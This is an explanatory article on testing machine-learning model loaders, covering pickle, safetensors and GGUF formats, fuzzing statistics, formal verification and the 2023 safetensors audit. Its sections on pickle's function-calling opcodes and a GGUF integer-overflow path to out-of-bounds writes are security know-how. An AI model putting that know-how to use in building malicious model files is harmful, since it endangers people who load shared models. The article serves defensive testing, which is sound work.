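# Testing machine learning model loaders with unit tests, property tests and fuzzing

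## How model files are loaded and how loaders are tested

A model loader is code that reads a machine learning model from a file and rebuilds it in memory. Training produces large arrays of numbers, called weights, which developers save to disk so that other people can use the model without training it again. Saving the model is called serialization, and turning the stored bytes back into program objects is called deserialization. Loaders have bugs like other software, and the files they read often come from strangers. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* counts 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January.

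An error in a model loader can crash the program that uses it, expose the contents of that program's memory or let whoever made the model file run commands on the machine. Developers look for such errors with three kinds of automated test. A unit test runs the code on a hand-picked input and compares the result with the expected one. A property test checks that a rule holds for many generated inputs. Fuzzing runs the program on a very large number of generated or mutated inputs and watches for failures. How well each method works on a loader depends on what the file contains and what the loader does with it.

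### From download to memory

A model repository usually holds several files, and a program that loads the model deserializes them with different code. The weights take up most of the space, and many are stored in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a pickle-based model file into three stages: the framework finds the pickle data inside the file, an interpreter executes it, and the resulting objects form the model. Finding the data already requires parsing, because frameworks such as PyTorch wrap pickle data in ZIP, TAR or other archives.

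Configuration specifies what the loader builds around the weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares the storage formats of five popular frameworks and finds large differences in how much of a model a file restores. Keras stores a JSON description of the architecture in a ZIP archive, and one call restores the whole model. A PyTorch "state dictionary" holds only the learned parameters, so the user has to supply the code that defines the model. The more a format restores, the more its loader has to interpret, because weights are arrays of numbers, while an architecture can include functions that the model's author wrote.

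Language models also need a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model processes. Some formats store the tokenizer in a separate file, while others embed it in the same file as the weights, sometimes with a chat template. The template is a short text, written in a language called Jinja, that specifies how to format a conversation for the model. A program that uses it also needs a Jinja interpreter.

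Training also produces checkpoints, snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume. These can be large. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026), the checkpoint of a language model with about three billion parameters was 18 GiB. The paper's measurements also help explain why training code still uses pickle. Safetensors, a newer format without executable content, was 1.24 to 1.87 times faster to read for all 11 models, but pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster to write once a checkpoint reached about 1 GiB. A team that saves often and restores rarely therefore has a reason to stay with pickle, and when it publishes its checkpoints, other people load those pickle files.

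Preprocessing caches and format converters also load files, though they are easy to overlook. Pipelines cache preprocessed data on disk, often as NumPy arrays, and a NumPy file can contain pickle data. Qin and colleagues had to open such files in NumPy's restricted mode to learn whether loading them required pickle. Format converters contain a loader for one format and a writer for another, so using an ordinary loader to convert a downloaded pickle file into a safer format still runs the pickle. Converters may also rearrange what they read. *modelDNA* (2026), a method for tracing which model descends from which, has to undo a reordering of attention weights that the usual converter applies to models of the Llama family. A test that simply compared the tensors before and after conversion would falsely report a failure.

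Some repositories also include their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs during loading if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` flag. Tests of a file parser do not cover this route, which *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

A pickle file is a program, which a comment in Python's source code describes as a sequence of opcodes, or instructions, that a virtual machine executes once each, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It keeps its working data in a stack and a memo. Opcodes push objects onto the stack and pop them off. The memo stores objects that the file has already built, so that an object that appears twice, or contains itself, needs only one copy. JSON cannot represent this kind of sharing, according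 to Python's *pickle* documentation.

Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, a security company's article from 2021, traces the machine as it rebuilds a small list, `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`. Leaving out the opcodes for version, framing and the memo, the steps are:

| Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | push an empty list | `[]` |
| MARK | push a marker | `[]`, mark |
| BININT1 | push the number 1 | `[]`, mark, `1` |
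| SHORT_BINUNICODE | push the string '2' | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'` |
| EMPTY_DICT | push an empty dictionary | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}` |
| BININT1, twice | push 3 and 4 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{}`, `3`, `4` |
| SETITEM | put the pair 3: 4 into the dictionary | `[]`, mark, `1`, `'2'`, `{3: 4}` |
| APPENDS | move everything above the marker into the list | `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` |
| STOP | return the top object | |

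Some pickle opcodes act outside the pickle machine by importing and calling Python objects. GLOBAL reads the names of a module and an object from the file, imports the module and pushes the object onto the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names taken from the stack. Extension opcodes hold only a number, which Python looks up in a registry, so the name of the imported object need not appear next to the opcode. REDUCE then pops a function and its arguments, calls the function and pushes the result.

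These opcodes have a legitimate use. A Python class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild an object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class that, on loading, calls a function to read its weights from another file. But the format has no way to distinguish that function from any other. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker needs a harmful function that already exists on the victim's machine. Such functions are easy to find, since Python's standard library includes some that run shell commands. Even an import can do damage, because importing a module executes its top-level code. Programmers can restrict which functions are available by overriding `find_class`, the method the unpickler uses to look up names, so that it accepts only those on an allowlist.

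Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes the instructions altogether. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the format's Rust library, a file has three parts:

- eight bytes that give the length N of the header, as an unsigned 64-bit integer;
- N bytes of JSON, which list each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end position in the data;
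- the data itself, up to the end of the file.

The header records some information twice, and a loader has to check that the two versions agree. A tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape 1 × 16 × 256 has 4,096 elements and needs 8,192 bytes, so its end position must be exactly 8,192 bytes after its start. Other rules guard against malicious files. Tensors may not overlap, so the loaded data can't be larger than the file. The data may not contain gaps, because someone could hide a file in another format between the tensors. The header may not exceed 100 MB, because parsing a huge piece of JSON could exhaust memory. The library does not check the tensor values, so infinities and "not a number" entries are accepted.

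GGUF came from the llama.cpp project, which runs language models on ordinary computers. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, dates the format's introduction to August 2023. According to the specification in Debian's *gguf.md*, a file begins with the four letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of key-value pairs. The pairs come next and contain the model's architecture, its tokenizer and other settings. The rest of the file consists of the tensor descriptions, each with a name, dimensions, number type and position, then some padding, and finally the tensor data.

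Almost everything in GGUF is preceded by a length or count, and since version 2 most of these are 64-bit numbers. The opening fields take up 24 bytes, so a 24-byte file can give its number of key-value pairs as 18 quintillion. Arrays can contain arrays, and the specification sets no limit on the depth. Each file can also set its own alignment, and the loader rounds each tensor's position to a multiple of that number of bytes. The specification requires the alignment to be a multiple of 8, which allows zero, but its rounding formula takes a remainder after division by the alignment. A loader that followed the specification exactly would therefore divide by zero if a file set its alignment to zero. More than one program has to handle these details correctly. llama.cpp reads GGUF with code in C and C++, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* page documents support for the format in Transformers.

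In the newest count, Qin and colleagues found pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories. These repositories had all appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and drew more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had put the share at 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, with 21% offering only pickle. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study covered popular repositories of every age, and older ones often keep a pickle copy after moving to safetensors. The earlier study also identified formats by file extension, which overcounts pickle somewhat. Of 1,266 suspect files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, Qin and colleagues found 580 that did not need pickle. New models do seem to use pickle much less, but repositories with pickle models accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in the earlier study. Many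 of those repositories also offered safetensors.

Numbers for the other two formats are less precise. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes safetensors as the default for many leading open models. For GGUF, news.baeke.info (2026), summarizing a report by Hugging Face, gives a 464% rise over seven months in repositories that declare the gguf library, compared with 16% for transformers. This growth rate doesn't measure GGUF's share of repositories, and it may partly reflect how uploaders label their files. There are also many other formats. Guo (2026) tracked 41 serialization formats across 56,533 Hugging Face models.

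### Permitted code execution and parsing mistakes

A loader can be unsafe even when it implements its format correctly. If a pickle file specifies a function and its arguments, a correct unpickler calls the function. Digregorio and colleagues classify several other settings as allowing arbitrary code execution by design, including TensorFlow's SavedModel format and Keras with safe mode switched off. Keras allows it through the Lambda layer, which can wrap any Python expression. The file stores the expression in compiled form, and the loader restores it. The only fix is to forbid part of the format. Developers have built restricted loaders that do this, but some have turned out to have security holes.

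Even when a format permits nothing dangerous, a loader can also fail because its parsing code mishandles a file that breaks the format's rules. huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats*, a guide from a bug bounty platform, takes its main example from GGUF. The loader reads the number of key-value pairs, multiplies it by the size of one entry, requests that much memory and fills it in a loop. Suppose an entry takes 32 bytes and the count in the file is 2<sup>59</sup>. The product is 2<sup>64</sup>, one more than a 64-bit integer can hold, so it is stored as 0, which is called an integer overflow. The loader then gets almost no memory but starts to write 2<sup>59</sup> entries into it, which is an out-of-bounds access. Out-of-bounds writes can corrupt neighbouring data and sometimes give an attacker control of the program, while out-of-bounds reads can leak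 data stored nearby.

Other parsing mistakes do not corrupt memory. A loader may run out of memory because it allocates space based on a large number in the header without checking it, or because it unpacks a small archive that expands enormously, a weakness that the safetensors documentation attributes to NumPy's zipped format. Path traversal occurs when the name of an archive entry points outside the target folder, so unpacking overwrites a file elsewhere on the disk. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* calls the variant in model files "archive slip" and lists it among the threats that existing tools miss, citing a scan of 4.47 million model versions by the security company Protect AI.

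The consequences of a parsing mistake depend heavily on the programming language. C and C++ do not check array bounds, so a bad index in a GGUF loader can go unnoticed. Ordinary Rust code, such as most of the safetensors library, stops the program at a bad index, which turns a possible takeover into a crash. The language makes little difference when a file format allows code execution. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code because the format contains only a header and raw numbers.

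All of this assumes an attacker who controls every byte of the file and a victim who only loads it. Digregorio and colleagues assume much the same, with code execution as the attacker's goal. The attacker can read the loader's source code and adapt the file to it. The loader should not trust any field because of its position or name, and a checksum inside the file does not help, because whoever changes the data can recompute it. Python's documentation suggests signing pickles with HMAC, which uses a shared secret key. That works between two machines at one company, but a person who downloads a model from an unknown uploader shares no key with them, and a signature would not show that the uploader was honest. Loader tests do not address weights that load correctly but make the model misbehave later.

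### Three kinds of test on a toy loader

A very small format is enough to show how the tests differ. Four bytes give a length *n*, as an unsigned integer with its lowest byte first, and *n* bytes of data follow. Here is a loader for it in C, with a serious mistake:

```c
int load(const uint8_t *file, size_t size, uint8_t **out, uint32_t *n) {
    if (size < 4) return -1;        // too short to hold a length
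    memcpy(n, file, 4);             // read the length
    *out = malloc(*n);              // request n bytes of memory
    memcpy(*out, file + 4, *n);     // copy n bytes of data
    return 0;
}
```

The function never compares *n* with the size of the file. If the length field in a seven-byte file is 5, the loader copies the file's three data bytes and the next two bytes in memory.

A unit test for this loader might supply the length 3 followed by the letters "abc" and expect "abc" back, and the faulty loader would pass. A second test might state a length of 5, supply the same three letters and expect an error. The loader returns success, so this test fails and reveals the missing check, but someone had to think of testing a file that is too short.

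Suppose the developer now adds the line `if (4 + *n > size) return -1;`. Both tests pass, but the loader is still wrong. The sum has 32 bits, so for the largest possible length, 4,294,967,295, it wraps around to 3, which is smaller than any file that reaches this line. Only four lengths wrongly pass the check because of this wraparound, and a test with randomly chosen lengths would hit one of them about once in a billion attempts. The correct check, `*n > size - 4`, avoids the addition.

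Property tests replace the chosen file with a rule. Hypothesis, the main Python library for them, generates the inputs, and after a failure it searches for the simplest input that still fails. The rule that people usually write first for serialization code is the round-trip property: saving an object and loading it again gives back the same object. With a Python wrapper around the toy loader, and a matching `save` function, it takes three lines:

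```python
@given(st.binary())
def test_round_trip(payload):
    assert load(save(payload)) == payload
```

This test catches disagreements between writer and reader. If `save` put the highest byte of the length first, or kept only one byte of it, the test would fail on a payload of one byte or of 256 bytes. It cannot catch the missing size check, however many inputs it tries, because `save` always writes a true length. For a loader that faces an attacker, the generator has to produce files instead of payloads:

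```python
@given(st.binary())
def test_any_file(data):
    try:
        payload = load(data)
    except MalformedFile:
        return
    assert save(payload) == data
```

The rule now requires the loader, for every possible file, either to reject the file or to return a payload that reproduces it exactly when saved. The original loader breaks this rule on a four-byte file whose stated length is nonzero but which contains no data. The test also exposes a mistake that the earlier tests missed. If a file's stated length is 3 but it holds ten bytes of data, the loader returns three bytes and ignores the rest.

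Fuzzing gives up most of the rule in exchange for volume. The tester writes a harness, a small function that passes each input from the fuzzer to the code under test:

```c
int fuzz_one(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t *out = NULL;
    uint32_t n;
    if (load(data, size, &out, &n) == 0) free(out);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly, often thousands of times a second. It starts from a collection of sample files called a seed corpus, which here could be the valid "abc" file and an empty one. It changes these files by flipping bits, cutting pieces off, joining files together and inserting numbers that often trigger bugs, such as 0 and the largest integer. Inserting these numbers quickly exposes the wraparound error in the repaired loader, which would take a billion tries to find by random guessing.

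Most modern fuzzers are also coverage-guided. The compiler adds a marker to each branch of the program, and the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch and mutates it further. The toy loader has too few branches for this to matter, but it matters for a GGUF loader from the first four bytes, which must be "GGUF". Random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so if the loader rejects everything else, the fuzzer will rarely reach the rest of the code. If the loader compares one letter at a time, each correct letter opens a new branch, and the fuzzer needs four searches over 256 values instead of one search over 4.3 billion. If the loader compares all four at once, a partial match reaches no new branch, and the tester needs a seed file that already begins with "GGUF". A structure-aware fuzzer uses knowledge of the format to build inputs. It can write a valid header, including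 the tensor list, and then corrupt only one of the offsets.

A fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors, because the program usually keeps running when the toy loader reads two bytes too many. A sanitizer makes such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, which huntr recommends for this work, surrounds blocks of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as it touches one. It does not report the addition of 4 to *n*, because C defines what happens when an unsigned integer wraps around, but it does report the copy that follows. A memory limit similarly flags the loader when it requests four gigabytes for a file of a few bytes.

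An oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test has passed or failed. In a unit test it is the expected value, and in a property test it is the stated property. A fuzzer normally relies on crashes, sanitizer reports and limits on time and memory, so it would not detect that the toy loader ignores the extra bytes at the end of its file. Differential testing gives the same input to several implementations and treats any disagreement as a possible bug, so nobody has to write down the right answer. Comparing the toy loader with a second one that rejected surplus bytes would reveal the problem. Loaders for real formats can also disagree in many ways. For example, the safetensors specification forbids duplicate names in the header but adds that not all parsers may respect this.

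Crashes and sanitizer reports do little to detect code execution that the file format permits. A pickle file can import a function, call it and finish loading without a memory error, so the fuzzer records a success. The tester has to add a rule about which functions and other objects a file may look up. Python's unpickler raises an audit event with the module and object names when it looks something up through `find_class`. A test harness can listen for this event and count any name outside an allowlist as a failure.

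## What a test run without failures can show

When a fuzzer finds a file that crashes a model loader, anyone can confirm the bug by running the loader on that file again, but the loader may still have bugs if the fuzzer finds none. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and this holds for any loader with more possible inputs than a computer could try. A run without failures still supports a weaker claim about how often the loader fails, but only under certain conditions, which matter a great deal when the files come from strangers.

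### The 3/n bound

Suppose a generator produces files independently of one another, and each file has the same probability *p* of making the loader fail. Then *n* files all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes it as very accurate for large *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications so far. If 100 patients have had no complications, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

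A fuzzer that runs 10,000 files a second tests a billion in just under 28 hours. If none of them fails, the bound on the failure rate is three per billion files. Even a rate that low can allow for a huge number of failing files. For example, a generator that fills 24 bytes, the length of GGUF's opening fields, with uniformly random values can produce 2<sup>192</sup> different files, about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>. With a failure rate of three in a billion, roughly 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> of those files could still break the loader.

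*p* depends as much on the generator as on the loader. Random bytes almost never begin with the letters GGUF, so a billion runs on random bytes without a failure would mostly show that the loader can reject files that aren't GGUF. A generator that writes valid headers might make the same loader fail within minutes.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The bound would measure the risk from an attacker only if attackers drew their files from the tester's generator. In the toy loader, four of the 4,294,967,296 possible lengths wrongly pass the faulty check `4 + *n > size`, so a random length triggers the bug with a probability of 0.93 in a billion. A test of a billion random lengths would miss the bug 39% of the time. The tester would then calculate a bound of three in a billion, which would be correct for random lengths. But an attacker who had read the source code would write one of the four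 lengths into a file and trigger the bug on the first attempt.

The time a fuzzer needs to hit such a value by chance depends on how many bits have to be right at once, and on whether it learns anything from a partial match:

| Target | Expected runs | Time at 10,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit value, no feedback | 4.3 billion | 5 days |
| One 64-bit value, no feedback | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 58 million years |
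| One 32-bit value, feedback after each byte | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| The same, when the fuzzer must also pick the right byte out of 1,000 | 1.02 million | 1.7 minutes |

These times are averages, so the fuzzer has a 63% chance of finding a 32-bit value within five days and needs about 15 days to reach 95%. Adding machines shortens that search, but a thousand of them would still need 58,000 years on average to find a 64-bit value.

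The third row is so much faster because a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that get partway through a check and builds on them. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) describes how the widely used fuzzer AFL does this. AFL gives each block of code a random number and counts, in a 64 KB table, how often the program moves from one block to another. It keeps a mutated input if the input causes a new transition or moves the count for a known transition into a new range. For example, the count enters a new range when a loop runs twice instead of once, but not when it runs 102 times instead of 101. In a byte-by-byte comparison, every correct byte causes a new transition, which gives the 4 × 256 runs in the third row.

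A single four-byte comparison gives no such feedback, so the search takes five days again. Some fuzzers, including libFuzzer, can recover part of the feedback by also recording how close the two sides of a comparison are. That does not help with a checksum, because changing one bit of the data changes the whole expected value. An attacker can compute the right checksum, so testers usually have the generator do the same or switch off the check in the harness.

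Even with feedback, what a fuzzer finds depends on how it divides its time. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observed that most mutated inputs exercise the same few paths, typically the ones that reject invalid files. They changed AFL to spend more effort on inputs that take rare paths, without changing its mutations. In tests on GNU binutils, a set of tools for program files, the modified version exposed three vulnerabilities that the original had missed in eight 24-hour runs.

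### Fuzzing as species discovery

The 3/*n* bound uses only the number of runs and the fact that none of them failed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses more information from the runs, with methods from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the nets have missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is how the program behaved on that input, such as which path the program took and whether it crashed.

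Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the fuzzer's next input belongs to species *i*. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen, which is the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> over all the unseen species. Nobody knows these values, but the Good-Turing estimator approximates their sum with a simple fraction:

discovery probability ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

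Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of singletons, species seen exactly once in *n* inputs. The formula works because a species remains unseen after *n* inputs with probability (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected discovery probability is the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> over all species. A species is seen exactly once with probability *n* *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding these probabilities and dividing by *n* gives the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, a negligible difference after millions of inputs. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimator during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches it as a way to judge a campaign that finds no vulnerabilities. The estimator needs only one campaign, whereas another method from ecology uses the overlap between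 two separate searches to estimate what remains undiscovered.

Böhme's worked example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library, with AFL and AddressSanitizer. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths were singletons. The estimated discovery probability was therefore 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs, which AFL ran in about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 singletons remained, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in ten million, or one new path about every 15 minutes.

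Böhme extends the estimate to residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. The definition of a species includes whether the input crashes, so a first crash always counts as a new species, even on a familiar path. The discovery probability is therefore an upper bound on the residual risk. This bound is not particularly tight, since the 3/*n* bound on crashes would have been about thirty times lower if the 124.8 million runs had been independent. The estimate is mainly useful for judging whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour and how much longer it would need to reach more.

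The method rests on several assumptions:

- The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it never writes files larger than 1 MB, a bug that needs a 2 MB file is outside the calculation.
- The same input must always produce the same behaviour, and the sanitizer or other check must be able to recognise the bug.
- The probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub> must stay roughly constant during the campaign.
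- The species seen once or twice must carry most of the information about the unseen ones. Böhme states this as a hypothesis and tests it on six programs.

The discovery probability covers only inputs that the fuzzer itself generates. If those inputs never get past the loader's check for the letters GGUF, they fall into the same few species, with almost no singletons, and the estimated probability is near zero. The estimate is accurate, because the next input is unlikely to show anything new, but most of the loader remains untested. A coverage report would reveal this immediately.

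Coverage-guided fuzzers also violate the assumption of constant probabilities, because each input they keep makes similar inputs more likely. The libjpeg-turbo campaign shows the effect. Based on the numbers of paths seen once and twice, Böhme's formula implies a total of about 6,400 paths using data from the first 12 hours, and about 5,200 using data from the first 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, more than the second estimate of the total. Early in the campaign, the formula for code coverage predicted a rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over five minutes, but coverage rose to 83.3%.

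*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided campaigns. A tester who trusts them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposed corrected estimators, which *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later tested on eight programs. One of these estimators still gave values that were too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, while another was too high by a factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme's own version reduced the overestimate to a factor of about 33.

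Lee and Böhme's improvement addresses a different weakness, which appears when testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths. A single run covers many blocks, so the first run might produce 23 singletons and a "probability" of 23. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, so the estimate can never exceed 1. With coverage guidance switched off, this cut the typical error to about a fifth of its previous size. In the four programs where they could measure the actual chance of finding a bug, the estimate was still far too high, with average errors of 38 to 348 times the true value. Overestimates waste computing time but do not create false confidence.

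Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the next input from the same fuzzer. It could help predict whether an attacker running that fuzzer would find a failure, but not whether one who reads the loader's source code would.

Failures that vary in size need other statistics. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates the largest difference in resource use between executions from the differences already observed. A similar approach might suit loaders whose time or memory use depends heavily on the file, where the worst case matters more than the number of distinct behaviours.

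### The cost of finding the next bug

If a week without failures is weak evidence, running the tests on more machines may strengthen it. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied how much more machines help, using data from nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. It concluded that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding a fixed number of additional bugs in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. If a hundredfold increase turns up five new bugs, another hundredfold increase should turn up at most about five more.

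If each input triggers a bug with probability *p*, the chance of finding it within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance stays near zero while *n* is much smaller than 1/*p* and climbs to nearly one soon after *n* passes 1/*p*. If a program has a few bugs that need a thousand inputs, a few that need a million and a few that need a billion, each thousandfold increase in inputs finds only the next few. This result depends on the spread in the bugs' probabilities, which Böhme and Falk describe as a power law. It does not hold if all the remaining bugs are equally likely, or if only one is left.

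For their main results, Böhme and Falk simulated larger groups of machines by dividing the times in the records of ordinary campaigns by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if the machines shared every discovery instantly. Their claim that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time therefore follows from that assumption. In a preliminary experiment they did run up to 32 fuzzers in parallel, and coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their discoveries scaled little better than fuzzers without coverage feedback. The campaign records do show that each doubling of a campaign's length tends to yield about the same number of new discoveries, or fewer. Among the exceptions was a three-month run of AFL on libxml2, an XML library, in which discoveries settled into one steady rate and later into a higher one, which shows that a discovery curve can rise again after it has flattened.

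A team that has already fuzzed a model loader for a month therefore gains little from one more week with the same setup. An attacker with the same setup also gains little, but can change it. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher who responded to the results, pointed out that better mutations can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find. A structure-aware generator for GGUF might need only a few thousand inputs to find a bug that random mutation hits once in a trillion.

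### What counts as a failure

All these figures also depend on the oracle. A billion runs without a crash bound the crash rate but not the rate of wrongly loaded tensors. Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed the library for safetensors, a small format, and found problems too varied for any single oracle to catch them all. They include a size calculation that may overflow, a panic (Rust's way of stopping a program after an error) on malformed JSON, rules loose enough that two parsers could read the same header differently, and a conversion tool that could run arbitrary code.

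| Oracle | Loader failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or time limit | Division by a zero alignment; endless recursion through nested arrays | A read just past the end of a buffer that happens to hit valid memory |
| Sanitizer | Reads and writes out of bounds; use of memory after its release | Wrong tensor values; a function call that the format permits |
| Undeclared exception | A panic or an unexpected Python error where the loader should report a malformed file | A malformed file that loads without any error |
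| Stated property | Surplus bytes that the loader ignores; a tensor that changes after saving and reloading | Anything the property leaves out; a mistake that the reader and writer share |
| Disagreement between implementations | Two parsers that choose different tensors for a duplicate name | A mistake that both implementations make |
| Forbidden side effect | A pickle import outside the allowlist; a file written outside the target folder | Harmful use of an allowed function; effects that the harness does not monitor |

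The first two rows require almost no knowledge of the format, but the others require decisions about what the loader should do. An undeclared exception is a failure only if the documentation lists the errors a caller should expect. Two implementations may also differ for a legitimate reason, such as a stricter limit on header size in one of them, so someone has to separate the harmless differences from the bugs.

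Detecting some failures requires combining oracles. In an optimised Rust build, an overflowing size calculation normally wraps around without a panic. If the wrapped size causes no bad memory access later, a crash oracle and a sanitizer both miss the overflow. A property that recalculates the size with unlimited precision would catch it on the first file that triggers it.

### Proof and bounded model checking

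Formal verification covers every input at once, so it avoids the problem of sampling. A bounded model checker treats the bytes of the file as unknowns, translates the code into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. The solver either finds values that violate the property being checked or proves that none exist. For the toy loader, the property would be that it never copies more data than the file contains. If the loader has the faulty check, the solver can find a violating length such as 4,294,967,295 without a billion guesses. With the correct check, `*n > size - 4`, it can confirm that the property holds for all 4.3 billion lengths.

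The bound applies mainly to loops, which the checker unrolls a limited number of times. If it unrolls GGUF's loop over key-value pairs ten times, the result covers only files with up to ten pairs, and a bug that needs an eleventh can remain. Kani, a model checker for Rust, has this limit unless the developer supplies a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. A full proof in a system such as Lean has no such limit but takes much more work. The best-known verified systems, the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler, each took many years of skilled labour.

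A proof covers only the stated property and the code that it models. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in which the attacker exploited an implementation of a protocol whose cryptography had been formally verified. Similarly, a proof that an unpickler implements the pickle format correctly would not show that loading a file is safe, because a correct unpickler calls whatever function the file specifies. A useful security property would have to restrict which functions a file can reach, and those functions would have to be safe with any arguments.

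As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof for a parser of safetensors, GGUF or pickle files, although a small project could easily have escaped notice. The closest project is *Model Asset Guard*, which uses Lean and Rust and advertises "machine-verified integrity for fixed model artifacts". Checking that a known file is intact is a different task from safely parsing an unknown one.

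Work on other formats suggests that a verified model parser is feasible. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a 2026 project on the deserializer for Binder, a system that Linux programs use to exchange messages. The company worked on translating the Rust code into Lean, and the first stage required no changes to the parsing logic, even though the code contains raw pointer casts and other unsafe operations. AI systems write proofs where they can, and Lean checks every proof and rejects invalid ones. Safetensors would be a good candidate for this method because its library is also in Rust and its format is much simpler than GGUF. The GGUF code in llama.cpp is in C and C++, so it would need different tools or a rewrite.

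## Unit tests and property tests in the safetensors audit

Safetensors has no machine-checked proof, but it has had an outside security review. In 2023 Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI wanted to make it their default format for saved models, and they ordered an audit from Trail of Bits first. Two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March, two person-weeks of work, and Trail of Bits checked the repairs on 26 April. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings on 3 May, none of them of high severity:

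| Finding | Severity | Result of the April check |
|---|---|---|
| Loader does not compare tensor positions with the size of the data | Medium | Files with surplus data no longer load |
| Tensor size calculation can overflow | Medium | Loader detects the overflow |
| Too few tests with malicious input | Medium | More tests and checks |
| Slicing code does not check its limits against the tensor's shape | Low | Code checks the shape |
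| Unclear JSON rules let parsers disagree | Low | Better documentation |
| Python dependencies lack version limits | Low | Limits added |
| Loader accepts tensors of size zero | Informational | Fix reverted |
| Saving can panic if the metadata does not convert to JSON | Informational | Code returns an error |
| Loader accepts infinities and "not a number" values | Informational | Documented |
| Conversion tool can run code from a pickle file | Undetermined | Warning and confirmation prompt |

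The sponsors' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, states its conclusion in the title. The auditors were more reserved, describing significant flaws and warning that a time-limited review does not produce a complete list of them. Both views are defensible, because none of the ten findings allows a safetensors file to run code, the risk that prompted the replacement of pickle, but several allow malformed files past the loader's checks.

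The auditors credit automated tools with three findings. A pattern-matching tool pointed to the possible panic during saving, a dependency scanner to the missing version limits, and a coverage tool to the low test coverage. They name no tool for the other findings, so they probably made most of them by reading the code. They also wrote property tests, but say only that one of these supported the finding about tensors of size zero.

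### High coverage with untested failure paths

The safetensors library had unit tests, integration tests, and fuzzers for deserialization and the Python bindings. The tests executed more than 87% of the lines in the Rust code. The auditors considered this coverage sufficient but concluded that the library's behaviour on malicious input was largely untested.

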